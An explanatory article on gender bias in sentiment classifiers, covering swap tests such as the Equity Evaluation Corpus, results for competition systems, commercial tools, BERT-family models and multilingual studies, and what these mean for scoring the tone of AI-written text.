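# Gender bias in sentiment classifiers and what it means for automated tone scoring of AI outputs

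## What sentiment classifiers do and what gender bias means in them

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels or scores a text by how positive or negative it is. Companies use classifiers on product reviews, and health researchers use them to track a population's mood through social media posts. Researchers and developers also apply them to text written by AI models, for instance to test whether a chatbot uses a different tone about women than about men. But classifiers often give different scores to two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, a gendered noun or a name. A measured difference in tone may therefore come from the AI model that wrote the text, the classifier that scored it, or both.

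The score is usually called valence and mostly runs from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), though some programs use −1 to +1. It is less clear what the score measures. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes the writer's feelings, the writer's attitude to a product or person, the feelings of people mentioned in the text, and the emotional colour of the wording. It notes that many systems detect only the last of these, whatever their builders set out to measure. "She was devastated when her husband died" will probably get a low score, although the writer may feel only sympathy and the sentence says nothing unfavourable about the woman. Researchers use a separate measure, called regard, for how favourably a text presents the person it describes.

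### Word lists, fine-tuned models and prompted language models

Three kinds of sentiment classifier are in use: word lists, models fine-tuned on labelled examples, and large language models that receive the task as a written instruction. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) treats them as successive generations, but the older kinds are still used because they are cheap and quick to run. How a classifier computes its score determines whether a word like "she" can change it.

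A word list pairs each entry with a label (positive or negative) or with a valence score, which people assign by hand or a program derives from a large body of text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepMind used about the simplest scorer one can build on such a list, which they describe in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019). The program counts the positive words in a text, p, and the negative words, n, and returns

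score = p / (p + n), or 0.5 if the text contains no listed words.

The sentence "She gave a brilliant talk with excellent slides, but the room was dreadful" has two positive words, "brilliant" and "excellent", and one negative word, "dreadful", so its score is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. Changing "She" to "He" doesn't change the score, because neither pronoun is on the list and so neither counts toward p or n. The same is true for a text of any length and for any swap between words that are not on the list. Huang and colleagues included this scorer for that reason, since they suspected that their two more accurate classifiers might have biases of their own.

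The protection fails when the list includes a gendered word. Mohammad (2022), in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*, gives the example of "harry", a verb with a negative meaning that is also a man's name. If the list contains it and the program ignores capital letters, "Harry gave a brilliant talk with excellent slides, but the room was dreadful" has two positive and two negative words and scores 0.5, while the same sentence about Sally scores 0.67. Mohammad also warns that lists can give low valence scores to terms for whole social groups, reflecting the raters' own associations, and advises removing such entries where the task calls for it. The effect is smaller but works the same way when a program averages the valences of the listed words in a text. If "sister" had a valence of 0.8 and "brother" 0.7 (invented numbers), swapping one for the other in a sentence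 with four listed words would move the average by 0.1 / 4, or 0.025.

Word lists also let anyone look up what each word contributed to a score, as *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) notes. But they are crude. A plain count treats "not brilliant" as praise. The formula above also gives a score of 1 to any text with positive words and no negative ones, whether it has one positive word or ten. This is a problem for scoring chatbot replies, because so many of them are uniformly pleasant. VADER, a popular word-list program, avoids some of these problems. According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the valences of the listed words, adjusted by rules, and rescales the sum to lie between −1 and +1. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the p / (p + n) scorer was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a fine-tuned model that Huang and colleagues also used.

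That fine-tuned model is the kind most people now mean by a sentiment classifier. Its developers start from a neural network that has already learned the patterns of a language from a large amount of unlabelled text. They then train it further on sentences, typically from reviews or tweets, that people have labelled as positive or negative. The finished model turns every word of the input, together with its context, into numbers and computes a probability for each label from them, rather than looking words up in a list. This lets it distinguish "not brilliant" from "brilliant", but it also means that a pronoun such as "she" can affect the score, because it goes through the same calculation as the adjective.

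*DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, published by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, documents a classifier trained on film-review sentences. It warns that the classifier's score for "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" depends on the country. The probability of "positive" is 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan, though neither sentence expresses an opinion. Mohammad calls such associations spurious correlations. The training material happened to connect a word with good or bad contexts, and the model applies that connection to texts where it means nothing. People still downloaded the classifier more than 3.7 million times in a single month, according to *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

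Most of those users presumably ran it as published, without retraining it or checking it on their own kind of text. Mohammad cautions that a classifier will probably perform poorly on text from a different domain or period than its training data, and AI-written prose is very different from film reviews and tweets.

The way a label is converted to a number also affects how large a gender difference appears. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) uses a tweet-trained classifier that labels each response negative, neutral or positive. The score is minus the classifier's confidence if the label is negative, zero if it is neutral, and plus its confidence if it is positive. If a reply about a woman has a probability of 0.48 for neutral and 0.47 for positive, its score is 0. If changing "she" to "he" shifts one percentage point from neutral to positive,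 the label becomes positive and the score rises to 0.48. A rule like this can turn a tiny response to a pronoun into a large score difference when the label changes, and into almost none when it doesn't.

The newest kind of classifier is a general language model with a prompt. A researcher can ask it to call a text positive, neutral or negative, but can equally write out criteria for politeness, warmth or directness and ask for a rating on each. A large language model that rates or compares texts against written criteria is called an LLM judge. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, set the arrangement down as a formula:

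ε ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text to judge, C is the judging instructions, ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, and ε is the score that the researcher extracts from the model P_LLM's reply. This method involves no training on labelled sentiment, and changing C changes what the judge measures.

Pauli and colleagues give their judge two texts and ask which shows more of a given quality, on a scale from −3 to 3. Because LLM judges may favour whichever text comes first, they run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and take half the difference of the two scores, ½(ε_a − ε_b). If the texts truly differ by d and the first position adds b, the two runs give d + b and −d + b, and half their difference is d, so the preference for the first position cancels. This method would not remove a preference tied to a word such as "bro" or "sister", because the word stays with its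 text when the order changes.

### Tone scoring of AI text

Tone scoring here means using an automatic scorer to rate the sentiment, warmth or politeness of AI-written text. The main reason for automating it is volume. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether AI summaries of women's care records differed in sentiment from those of men's. Such a difference matters because councils allocate care according to need and a care worker may see only the summary. The study took the records of 617 older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had four AI models summarise every version at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. That is too many for people to read for tone, and few readers could apply a consistent standard across them.

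Other comparisons of women and men start from a request rather than a record. Pauli and colleagues asked 13 language models for persuasive messages, such as one to a female or a male coworker about swapping lunch shifts, and had their judge compare the results on 19 categories, including politeness and affection. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave a model the opening of a text to continue, changing only the pronoun across eleven sets of pronouns. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 with an off-the-shelf classifier trained on tweets. For each opening, they calculated the average distance of the eleven scores from their mean. They then averaged these distances across all openings and subtracted the result from 1 to get what they call sentiment neutrality. They acknowledge that the classifier may have biases of its own, which their measure cannot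 separate from those of the model being tested.

Developers and researchers also score tone for purposes unrelated to gender. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound more caring and measured the change with a score called SocioT Warmth. GPT-2, an early language model, estimates how probable a text is after the words "The friend said" and after "The stranger said", and the score is the logarithm of the ratio. A high score means the text resembles what people write in close relationships. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) uses an LLM judge, which rates an assistant's warmth from 0 to 3 and gives a short rationale. Tone scores also have commercial uses, such as measuring how AI answers speak of a brand. *Query Language Sensitivity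 in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* cautions that a negative score of this kind does not establish hostility or even a negative statement about the brand.

### Offset error, detection error and real differences

People use "gender bias" in this area for three different things, and only two of them are faults of the scorer.

An offset error is a shift in the score caused by gendered words, regardless of the rest of the text. A classifier has one if it gives "My daughter feels devastated" a lower score than "My son feels devastated". The pair comes from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). The error can go in either direction, and it depends on the gender of the people mentioned in the text, not the gender of the writer.

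A classifier makes a detection error when it misses sentiment more often in one gender's way of writing than in the other's. For example, it might mark a woman's "I'm so happy with this!" as positive but an equally pleased man's "Does the job, can't fault it" as neutral. Every classifier misses some sentiment, so a single example isn't enough to show this error; the miss rates for the two genders must differ. The title of *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) refers to this kind of error. Mohammad makes the same distinction between systematic errors on a group's utterances and systematic errors on utterances that mention the group.

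The remaining possibility is that the text itself treats women and men differently. If an AI model writes "a brilliant analyst" in a man's reference and "a pleasant colleague" in a woman's, a classifier that scores the man's higher is working correctly, and the bias is in the model that wrote the references.

Detection error can affect AI text, even though no man or woman wrote it, because a model can vary its style with the person it addresses. In an example from Pauli and colleagues, a model wrote messages inviting a brother and a sister to learn a language. The message to the brother said it would be "a game-changer" for both siblings' careers, while the message to the sister mentioned "quality time together". A tone score should reflect any difference in warmth that a human reader would find between the two. But if the scorer is also better at recognising friendliness in the second style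 than in the first, it will overstate that difference.

The usual check for offset error is the swap test, also called a counterfactual test. The tester copies a text, changes every "he" to "she", every "husband" to "wife" and so on, and scores both versions. The score gap is the average score for the female versions minus the average for the male versions. Since only the gendered words differ, a consistent gap can only come from the scorer's response to them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a test of this kind for 219 systems in 2018. Rickman ran one on his candidate classifiers, using the original care records, before applying any of them to the summaries.

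A swap isolates the scorer's behaviour only if it is made in the text that the scorer receives. Huang et al. and Shan et al. swap words in the prompt instead, so the AI model writes a new text for each version, and any gap between their scores combines the model's behaviour with the scorer's. Even a swap in the scored text doesn't reveal detection error, because both copies have the same style and a classifier that misses the sentiment in one will usually miss it in the other.

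Making the copies takes some care because "her" becomes "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. Some texts also have no sensible counterpart. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or a history of mastectomy, since they would have described a different situation with the pronouns changed.

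## Tests that change one word in a made-up sentence

The best-known swap test of sentiment classifiers uses the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad made for the test, such as "My aunt feels furious" and "I talked to him yesterday". Many later researchers have reused or translated these sentences, so any weakness in the corpus affects their results too.

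### How the corpus works

The sentences come from eleven templates. Seven have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "PERSON feels EMOTION" and "The conversation with PERSON was EMOTION". The other four have a slot only for the person, as in "I saw PERSON in the market" and "PERSON has two children".

The person slot takes one of sixty entries. Twenty form ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", "this girl" and "this boy", and "my mom" and "my dad". The other forty are first names, twenty female and twenty male. In each group, half the names are common among African Americans and half among European Americans, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested for racial bias. The emotion slot takes one of twenty words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each of the seven emotional templates therefore gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences, and each of the four neutral templates gives 60,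 for a total of 8,640.

In the template about a conversation, with "heartbreaking" as the emotion word, a classifier might give "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" a valence of 0.21 and the same sentence about "my dad" 0.18 (invented numbers). The difference, female minus male, is +0.03. Each of the ten noun pairs gives one such difference. First names have no natural partners, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtracted the average score for all the male names from the average for all the female names and counted the result as an eleventh difference. There are 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 combinations of template and emotion word, so each system gets 11 × 144 = 1,584 comparisons.

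A paired t-test then shows whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance. It computes

t = d / (s / √n)

where d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how widely they scatter), and n is 1,584. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a t that large less than 5% of the time. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race on each of 219 submissions. At the 5% level, about 22 of those would come out significant even if no system had any bias. They therefore divided the threshold by 438, to about 0.0001.

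Even so, the test detects very small differences. The stricter threshold corresponds to a t of about 3.9, and √1,584 is about 40, so a system fails once its average difference exceeds roughly a tenth of s. If s is 0.02, an average of 0.002 is enough. A significant result therefore shows the direction of the average difference but little about its size. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although "my mom" and "my dad" appear in 144 of them, so it probably fails somewhat more systems than it should.

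### Results for 219 competition entries

The systems came from SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition on detecting emotion in tweets. Systems scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for the intensity of the writer's anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for valence. Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions. The organisers also told the teams to run the same systems on a second file and didn't reveal what it was until after the competition, so no team could have adjusted its system to pass.

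| Score predicted | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of submissions consistently gave one gender higher scores. On valence, 22 of 36 rated the sentences about women as more positive, 9 rated those about men as more positive, and 5 did neither. On fear, 23 systems gave higher scores to sentences about men and 12 to those about women. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the results are in line with common stereotypes, such as that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The split on sadness was nearly even, which fits the stereotype about women less well.

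The differences were mostly small. In the 22 submissions that gave women higher valence, the average difference was 0.023 among pairs where the female sentence scored higher and 0.013 among pairs where it scored lower. For all submissions with a significant result, these averages were at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. They overstate the score gap because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged each direction separately, while the score gap combines both directions, which partly cancel. If the female sentence had scored higher in 70% of pairs (an invented share) and lower in the rest, a typical one of those 22 submissions would have a gap of 0.7 × 0.023 − 0.3 × 0.013, or about 0.012.

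Scores for individual pairs could differ far more. The largest difference in any submission was 0.34, a third of the scale. For some systems, the range from the most negative to the most positive difference reached 0.57, so the same system must have scored some sentences much higher for women and others much higher for men. Averaging over thousands of texts might hide these differences, but they could make a comparison of two particular texts badly wrong.

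Differences were somewhat larger on sentences without emotion words, such as "I saw my sister in the market". Across all 36 valence submissions, the average difference was 0.025 where the female sentence scored higher and 0.017 where it scored lower, compared with 0.020 and 0.014 on the full corpus. Perhaps a gendered word affects the score more when the sentence contains little other information about sentiment. But the increase is mostly confined to valence; on anger, for example, the averages hardly changed. Far fewer systems had a significant result on these sentences (5 of 36 on valence, all higher for women), probably mainly because there are only 44 comparisons. With so few, the average difference has to exceed about 0.6 of a standard deviation to be significant at the same threshold, compared with a tenth on the full corpus.

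A system can pass the t-test by scoring erratically, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the system is safe. The test checks only whether the average difference is zero, and large differences in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a system that adds 0.05 for "my wife" and subtracts 0.05 for "my sister" may pass. On the four emotion tasks, the systems that passed had average differences of 0.040 to 0.049 in each direction, while those that failed had at most 0.025. On valence, the two groups were about equal. Most of the systems that passed had also done poorly on the competition's tweets.

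Many of the most accurate systems also scored the sentences differently by gender. Two of the top five systems for anger had a significant gender difference, as did four of the top five for joy and four of the top five for sadness. But the ten or fifteen best systems tended to have a narrower range of differences than those in the middle of the ranking.

### Commercial products and newer models

These were research systems built for a competition, and many combined neural networks with features taken from word lists. The results don't show how a commercial product would behave.

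Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. All three products labelled simple statements of identity, such as "I am a black woman", as neutral every time. But a classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned on film reviews always returned "negative" when the identity was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and "positive" when it was Asian or straight. They caution that passing doesn't make the three products fair, only "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

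Ribeiro and colleagues also replaced people's names in tweets to airlines. They counted a failure if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Microsoft's product failed 2.4% of the tests, Amazon's 9.1% and Google's 15.1%. In the examples they print, the new name has the same gender as the old one ("Sharon" becomes "Erin" and "Jon" becomes "Sean"), so the failures mostly seem to reflect sensitivity to names in general. If replacing one woman's name with another's can change a product's label in 15% of tests, then a change after replacing "Sharon" with "Sean" is weak evidence of gender bias. Averaging over twenty names of each gender, as in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, reduces this noise. The figures date from November 2019, with similar results in April 2020, and the companies may well have changed their products since.

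Most later runs of the corpus itself used classifiers that researchers had trained for the purpose. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) tested models built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many classifiers start from. Its valence model scored the female sentence higher in 328 of 385 pairs with joy words, 335 of 385 with fear words and 283 of 385 with sadness words. Most of the competition entries leaned in the same direction.

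Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, got the opposite result. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later model in the BERT family, on the competition's valence data. The model scored sentences about men as significantly more positive on six of the seven emotional templates, and the scores did not differ significantly on the seventh.

In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) used prompts instead of fine-tuning. They asked four small language models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, to rate the intensity of the emotion in each sentence from 1 to 100. All four gave marginally higher scores for women. These scores measure intensity rather than valence, so a higher score for "Alonzo feels miserable" means more misery. A model that rates every emotion as stronger in women would rate happy sentences about women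 as happier and sad ones as sadder.

The direction of the bias thus depends on the classifier, so users who want to know it have to test the one they are using. Testing several also helps to distinguish one tool's peculiarities from a general pattern, which is partly why *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024) examines thirteen Bengali sentiment tools for identity bias.

### Spanish, Arabic, German, Japanese and Chinese

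Results in other languages are also mixed. In *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022) translated the corpus into Spanish and Arabic and made new English versions with different first names. They trained five kinds of model to rate anger, fear, joy and sadness, and used a regression to estimate how much a model's score changed when a sentence was about a woman. The changes were mostly small, and their direction often differed between languages, emotions and models.

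Results conflicted even when the templates and noun phrases stayed the same and only the names changed. In English, a multilingual version of BERT had a gender coefficient for anger of +0.018 with the original Black and white names, and −0.014 with a list of Latino and Anglo names. A positive coefficient means the model predicted more anger in sentences about women. Both coefficients were statistically significant, so the choice of names determined whether the model appeared to overstate or understate women's anger. However, the models were weak. Câmara and colleagues trained only a small network on top of the unchanged pretrained networks, and the correlation with human ratings of tweets ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

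In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) built swap tests for Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, with 3,200 to 4,928 gender pairs in each. Native speakers helped translate the templates and changed them where a literal version would sound odd. For instance, Chinese doesn't use reflexive pronouns as English does, so "found herself in a situation" became "was in a situation". German and Spanish needed extra forms because other words in the sentence have to agree with the person's gender.

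The classifiers learned from Amazon reviews to give a score from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). One set used only which words a review contained, and the other started from a version of BERT for the review's language. The word-based classifiers had the largest gender differences in all five languages (the four new ones and English), often with lower scores for men. They were also less accurate, whereas in the 2018 competition the less accurate systems were not consistently more biased. English classifiers tended to have smaller gender differences than those in the other four languages.

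A developer with no labelled Japanese reviews can fine-tune a multilingual pretrained model on English reviews and use it on Japanese text. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, compared this approach with training in a single language. In Japanese, the gender difference went from almost nothing with single-language training to a clear bias against men with transfer, partly because the transferred classifier gave too many sentences about women the top score.

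Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted that the effect would depend on a language's grammar. German and Spanish mark gender on many words, so a model trained on one of them alone should learn a lot of information about gender, and training it on other languages too should dilute that information. English, Japanese and Chinese mark gender less, so training on other languages should add to it. As predicted, multilingual models had larger gender differences than single-language models in English, Japanese and Chinese, and smaller differences in German and Spanish.

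They also found that the bias varied substantially between copies of a classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, although the copies were about equally accurate on reviews. To deal with this, they trained each classifier five times and took a majority vote. This variation between copies may explain some of the contradictions between other studies. It also means that a developer who retrains a classifier on the same data can't assume that the results of an earlier swap test still apply.

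The same study helps show what a 3% difference means. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, so 3% of it is 0.12 points per review on average, or 12 points per hundred reviews. Twelve of those hundred reviews could each score one point too low, or three could fall from the highest score to the lowest while the other ninety-seven are correct. The average is the same, but a business that reads its one-star reviews individually would notice the second case much sooner.

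In Chinese, the two classifiers had average gender differences of similar size, but changing the gender mostly moved a sentence's score by one point in the classifier trained in one language, and often moved it from one extreme to the other in the transferred one. The 3% figure comes from the averages in the 2018 competition and is not a safety limit. *Bias Beyond English* calls its use as a guide arbitrary, because an acceptable difference depends on the application.

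### Objections to the method

No one has rated the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus for valence, so there are no correct scores to compare a classifier's with. This matters less for a swap test, which, as Ribeiro and colleagues explain, checks a relationship between two predictions. Whatever the right score for "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" is, the sentence about "my dad" should get the same one. The method therefore also works on large amounts of unlabelled text.

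But without labels, the test can't show which of two different scores is wrong, or whether two equal scores are correct. A program that returned 0.5 for every sentence would pass. The p / (p + n) word count described earlier can also pass, despite its many errors. A swap test therefore needs a separate accuracy test.

The templates are a more serious problem. They are short, there are only eleven, and three-quarters of the emotion words are negative, whereas most chatbot replies are long and pleasant. To test how much the exact wording matters, Seshadri and colleagues rewrote the seven emotional templates in forty ways, changing the tense, punctuation or word order, or substituting synonyms. For example, "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION" became "PERSON is feeling EMOTION due to the situation". A small group of experts reviewed the new versions. For 13 of the 40, the result for their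 RoBERTa classifier differed from the result with the original template. Nine went from a significant difference in favour of men to no significant difference, three did the opposite, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

This weakens any conclusion that depends on one template, or on whether a result is just above or just below a threshold. It weakens the overall direction less, because 28 of the 40 rewritten templates still gave men significantly higher scores and only one gave women significantly higher scores. The obvious remedy is to use many wordings and report the size of the difference for each. *Bias Beyond English* also recommends testing with several paraphrases.

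Adding more wordings doesn't make the test sentences longer, and it isn't clear whether longer text would increase or reduce the effect. Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that the effect could be bigger in more complex sentences, which may contain several gendered words. But longer text also has more words that aren't gendered, which could dilute the effect. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), which swaps words in real reviews, reports average differences of only about 0.001 to 0.004 for RoBERTa classifiers. Made-up sentences are probably useful for finding out whether a classifier responds to gendered words at all, but a poor guide to how much that matters in a full page of text.

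First names also suggest a person's race, class and age, so a difference in scores between "Latoya" and "Harry" could come from any of these. Pairs such as "my aunt" and "my uncle" have less of this problem, and they make up ten of the eleven comparisons in each set.

Even a well-made pair of sentences may not deserve identical scores. Readers may suspect domestic violence more readily in "I made my wife feel terrified" than in the same sentence about a husband, and may rate the first as more negative. Some pairs also differ slightly in meaning. Many women call a female friend "my girlfriend," but few men call a male friend "my boyfriend." A classifier trained on human ratings could learn such differences, and that would be correct if its task is to predict readers' ratings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept that scores shouldn't have to be equal for some tasks, such as detecting hate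 speech, where the group mentioned can change what a sentence means.

For sentiment, the objection explains only part of the results. Five of the competition's valence systems consistently rated the neutral sentences higher for women, though it is hard to see why "I talked to my aunt yesterday" should be more positive than "I talked to my uncle yesterday". The valence systems also can't all be reproducing a reaction that readers share, because 22 of them leaned towards women and 9 towards men, even though all the teams had the same labelled tweets to train on.

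Whether a difference in scores is a problem also depends on what the score is for. If "my wife" alone lowers the score, it distorts comparisons of how an AI model writes about women and men, even if human readers would react the same way. Ratings from people could show how much of the difference readers share. One group would rate the female version of each sentence and another the male version, and the gap between their ratings would replace zero as the expected difference between the classifier's scores.

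## Swaps in real reviews, and where the difference comes from

Film reviews are much longer than the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and people wrote them for their own reasons. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Sophie Jentzsch and Cigdem Turan trained sentiment classifiers on half of a set of 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database and used the other half to test the classifiers for offset error.

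### Film reviews in a female and a male version

Jentzsch and Turan made two versions of each test review, one with every gendered word from a list made female and one with every such word made male. "He leaves his wife" becomes "she leaves her wife" in the female version and "he leaves his husband" in the male version. They used three lists: five pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs that are mostly family words, and 341 pairs of all kinds. About five in six reviews contain a word from the longest list.

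The classifiers came from seven pretrained models: DistilBERT, a smaller and faster BERT, and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the more compact ALBERT. Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned each model on the original reviews, on reviews without the gendered words, and on a doubled set with a female and a male copy of every review. They repeated the last two treatments for each of the three word lists, which gave 49 classifiers. There were 63 results because they tested the seven classifiers trained on original reviews with all three lists.

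They summarised each result in two ways. If f is the score of a review's female version, m the score of its male version and N the number of reviews, the measures are

score gap = Σ(f − m) / N

mean absolute difference = Σ|f − m| / N

(Jentzsch and Turan subtract in the other order, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.) Three invented reviews show why both are needed:

| Review | Female version | Male version | Difference |
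|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

The differences add up to zero, so the score gap is 0. Without their signs they add up to 0.12, so the mean absolute difference is 0.04.

Of the 63 results, 57 were highly significant. The male versions scored higher in 41 of these and the female versions in 16, whereas most valence systems in the 2018 competition leaned towards women. The differences were small. These are the figures for classifiers trained on the original reviews and tested with the longest word list, leaving out reviews whose score didn't change:

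| Pretrained model | Score gap | Mean absolute difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.0016 | 0.0047 | 81% |
| BERT base | −0.0035 | 0.0056 | 82% |
| BERT large | −0.0009 | 0.0082 | 81% |
| RoBERTa base | −0.0020 | 0.0036 | 82% |
| RoBERTa large | −0.0023 | 0.0044 | 82% |
| ALBERT base | +0.0023 | 0.0089 | 69% |
| ALBERT large | −0.0137 | 0.0172 | 78% |

BERT large has the smallest score gap but the third-largest mean absolute difference, because its errors mostly cancel. It scored 11,633 reviews higher in the male version and 9,128 higher in the female version. For ALBERT large the split was 15,594 to 5,095, and the errors cancelled much less.

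Jentzsch and Turan conclude that larger models carry more gender bias, because the large version of each model had larger absolute differences. That may be right, but their classifiers were not very accurate. In *BiasFinder*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several of the same models on the same collection of reviews and reached 89% to 95% accuracy. Across the 63 results, less accurate classifiers tended to have larger absolute differences (a correlation of −0.48), so a better-trained classifier might have smaller ones.

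### Why long reviews give small differences

One likely reason for the small figures is dilution: a pronoun is one word among two hundred. Another is the way a classifier with two labels produces its score. It computes a total, z, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose a swap adds 0.2 to z. If the review is evenly balanced, z is 0 and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the review is clearly favourable, with z at 4, the score rises only from 0.982 to 0.985. Most reviewers make their verdict clear, so the same response to a gendered word will barely change most scores but will have a large effect on a few undecided reviews.

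Asyrofi and colleagues replaced names and pronouns in real reviews and checked whether the sentiment label changed. It changed for one review that calls a film "a piece of crap" and ends with "My score: 10". The only difference between the two versions was whether the character was Benedetto ("he") or Elaisha ("she").

Their results also show that the classifier that does best on templates can do worst on real reviews. They gave five classifiers trained on film reviews the same rewritten reviews and the same sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The one built on ALBERT had the fewest label changes on the corpus, 2,678, and the most on the real reviews, 14,966. The two counts can't be compared directly, because the tests contain different numbers of pairs. The ranking also depended on the kind of natural text. Muppet, a variant of RoBERTa, had the fewest changes of the five on film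 reviews, but the most when they trained and tested all five on tweets. Some of these label changes probably reflect the particular names rather than gender, as with the airline tweets described earlier.

### Five off-the-shelf tools and an earthquake

In the more recent *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025) tested five tools that people use as published: three word-list programs (SentimentR, TextBlob and VADER), Microsoft's Azure service and a RoBERTa classifier. They wrote 18 sets of sentences such as "My wife is in an earthquake", each with a female, a male and a neutral word. They also collected 10,053 posts from X on the morning after the Morocco earthquake of September 2023 and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 137 that contained gendered words.

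Their index compares the original text (o) and the gender-reversed text (r) with the neutral version (n):

index = |o − n| + |r − n|

For tools that return probabilities, the index sums this over the three labels. The index doesn't measure the difference between women and men. SentimentR scored "My wife is in an earthquake" and the "husband" version −0.20 each, and the "spouse" version 0.04. The index is therefore about 0.49, although the tool scored wife and husband the same. For "daughter" (0.04), "son" (−0.20) and "child" (0.04), the index is only 0.24, although the tool scored the genders differently.

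In the published scores, Azure gave "My aunt is in an earthquake" a 0.85 probability of being negative and the same sentence about an uncle 0.67. It gave "My girlfriend is an earthquake" 0.60 and the same sentence about a boyfriend 0.77. Over all 18 pairs, the female sentences averaged 0.01 higher than the male ones, while the mean absolute difference was 0.06. Azure labeled all these sentences "negative", so a test that checks only labels would have found no difference.

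VADER and TextBlob had an index of zero on the made-up sentences, but only because they called every one of them neutral.

For the three tools that had reacted to the made-up sentences, the average index was lower on the real posts, falling from 0.21 to 0.04 for SentimentR, from 0.27 to 0.07 for RoBERTa and from 0.29 to 0.18 for Azure. Azure's 0.18 corresponds to about five percentage points of probability moving from one label to another in each of the two comparisons. Yeganegi and colleagues conclude that none of the five tools has a drastically large bias.

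This supports two of the older results. Current tools still respond to gendered words, and they usually respond less in natural text than in a six-word sentence. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference in the real posts. The sample is also narrow, with 137 posts about one disaster.

### How a gendered word gains weight

A gendered word can affect a score because of the labelled training texts, pretraining, or the word's entry in a word list.

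The effect of labels is easiest to follow in a linear word-count classifier, which scores a text by adding up the weights of its words. Training sets the weights so that the scores come close to the labels people gave. Suppose "aunt" occurs in a handful of training tweets about birthdays and "uncle" in a handful about funerals. Training usually penalises large weights, so it divides the positive weight between "birthday" and "aunt", with perhaps +0.10 and +0.02, and the negative weight between "funeral" and "uncle", with perhaps −0.12 and −0.03. Every sentence about an aunt then scores 0.05 higher than the same sentence about an uncle. With more tweets, including some about aunts at funerals, the weights for "aunt" and "uncle" would probably move towards zero.

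Kiritchenko and Mohammad included a word-count classifier, SVM-Unigrams, in their 2018 test as a baseline. It was trained only on the competition's labelled tweets, without a word list or pretrained network, and it still scored sentences about women and men differently. The gap between its most negative and most positive differences was 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the task, compared with up to 0.57 for other systems. It tended to score sentences about men higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences about women higher for valence. The labelled tweets were therefore enough to produce a gender difference. But most of the other systems with a significant difference on anger gave higher scores to sentences about women, so other resources or training methods can evidently reverse the difference learned from the tweets.

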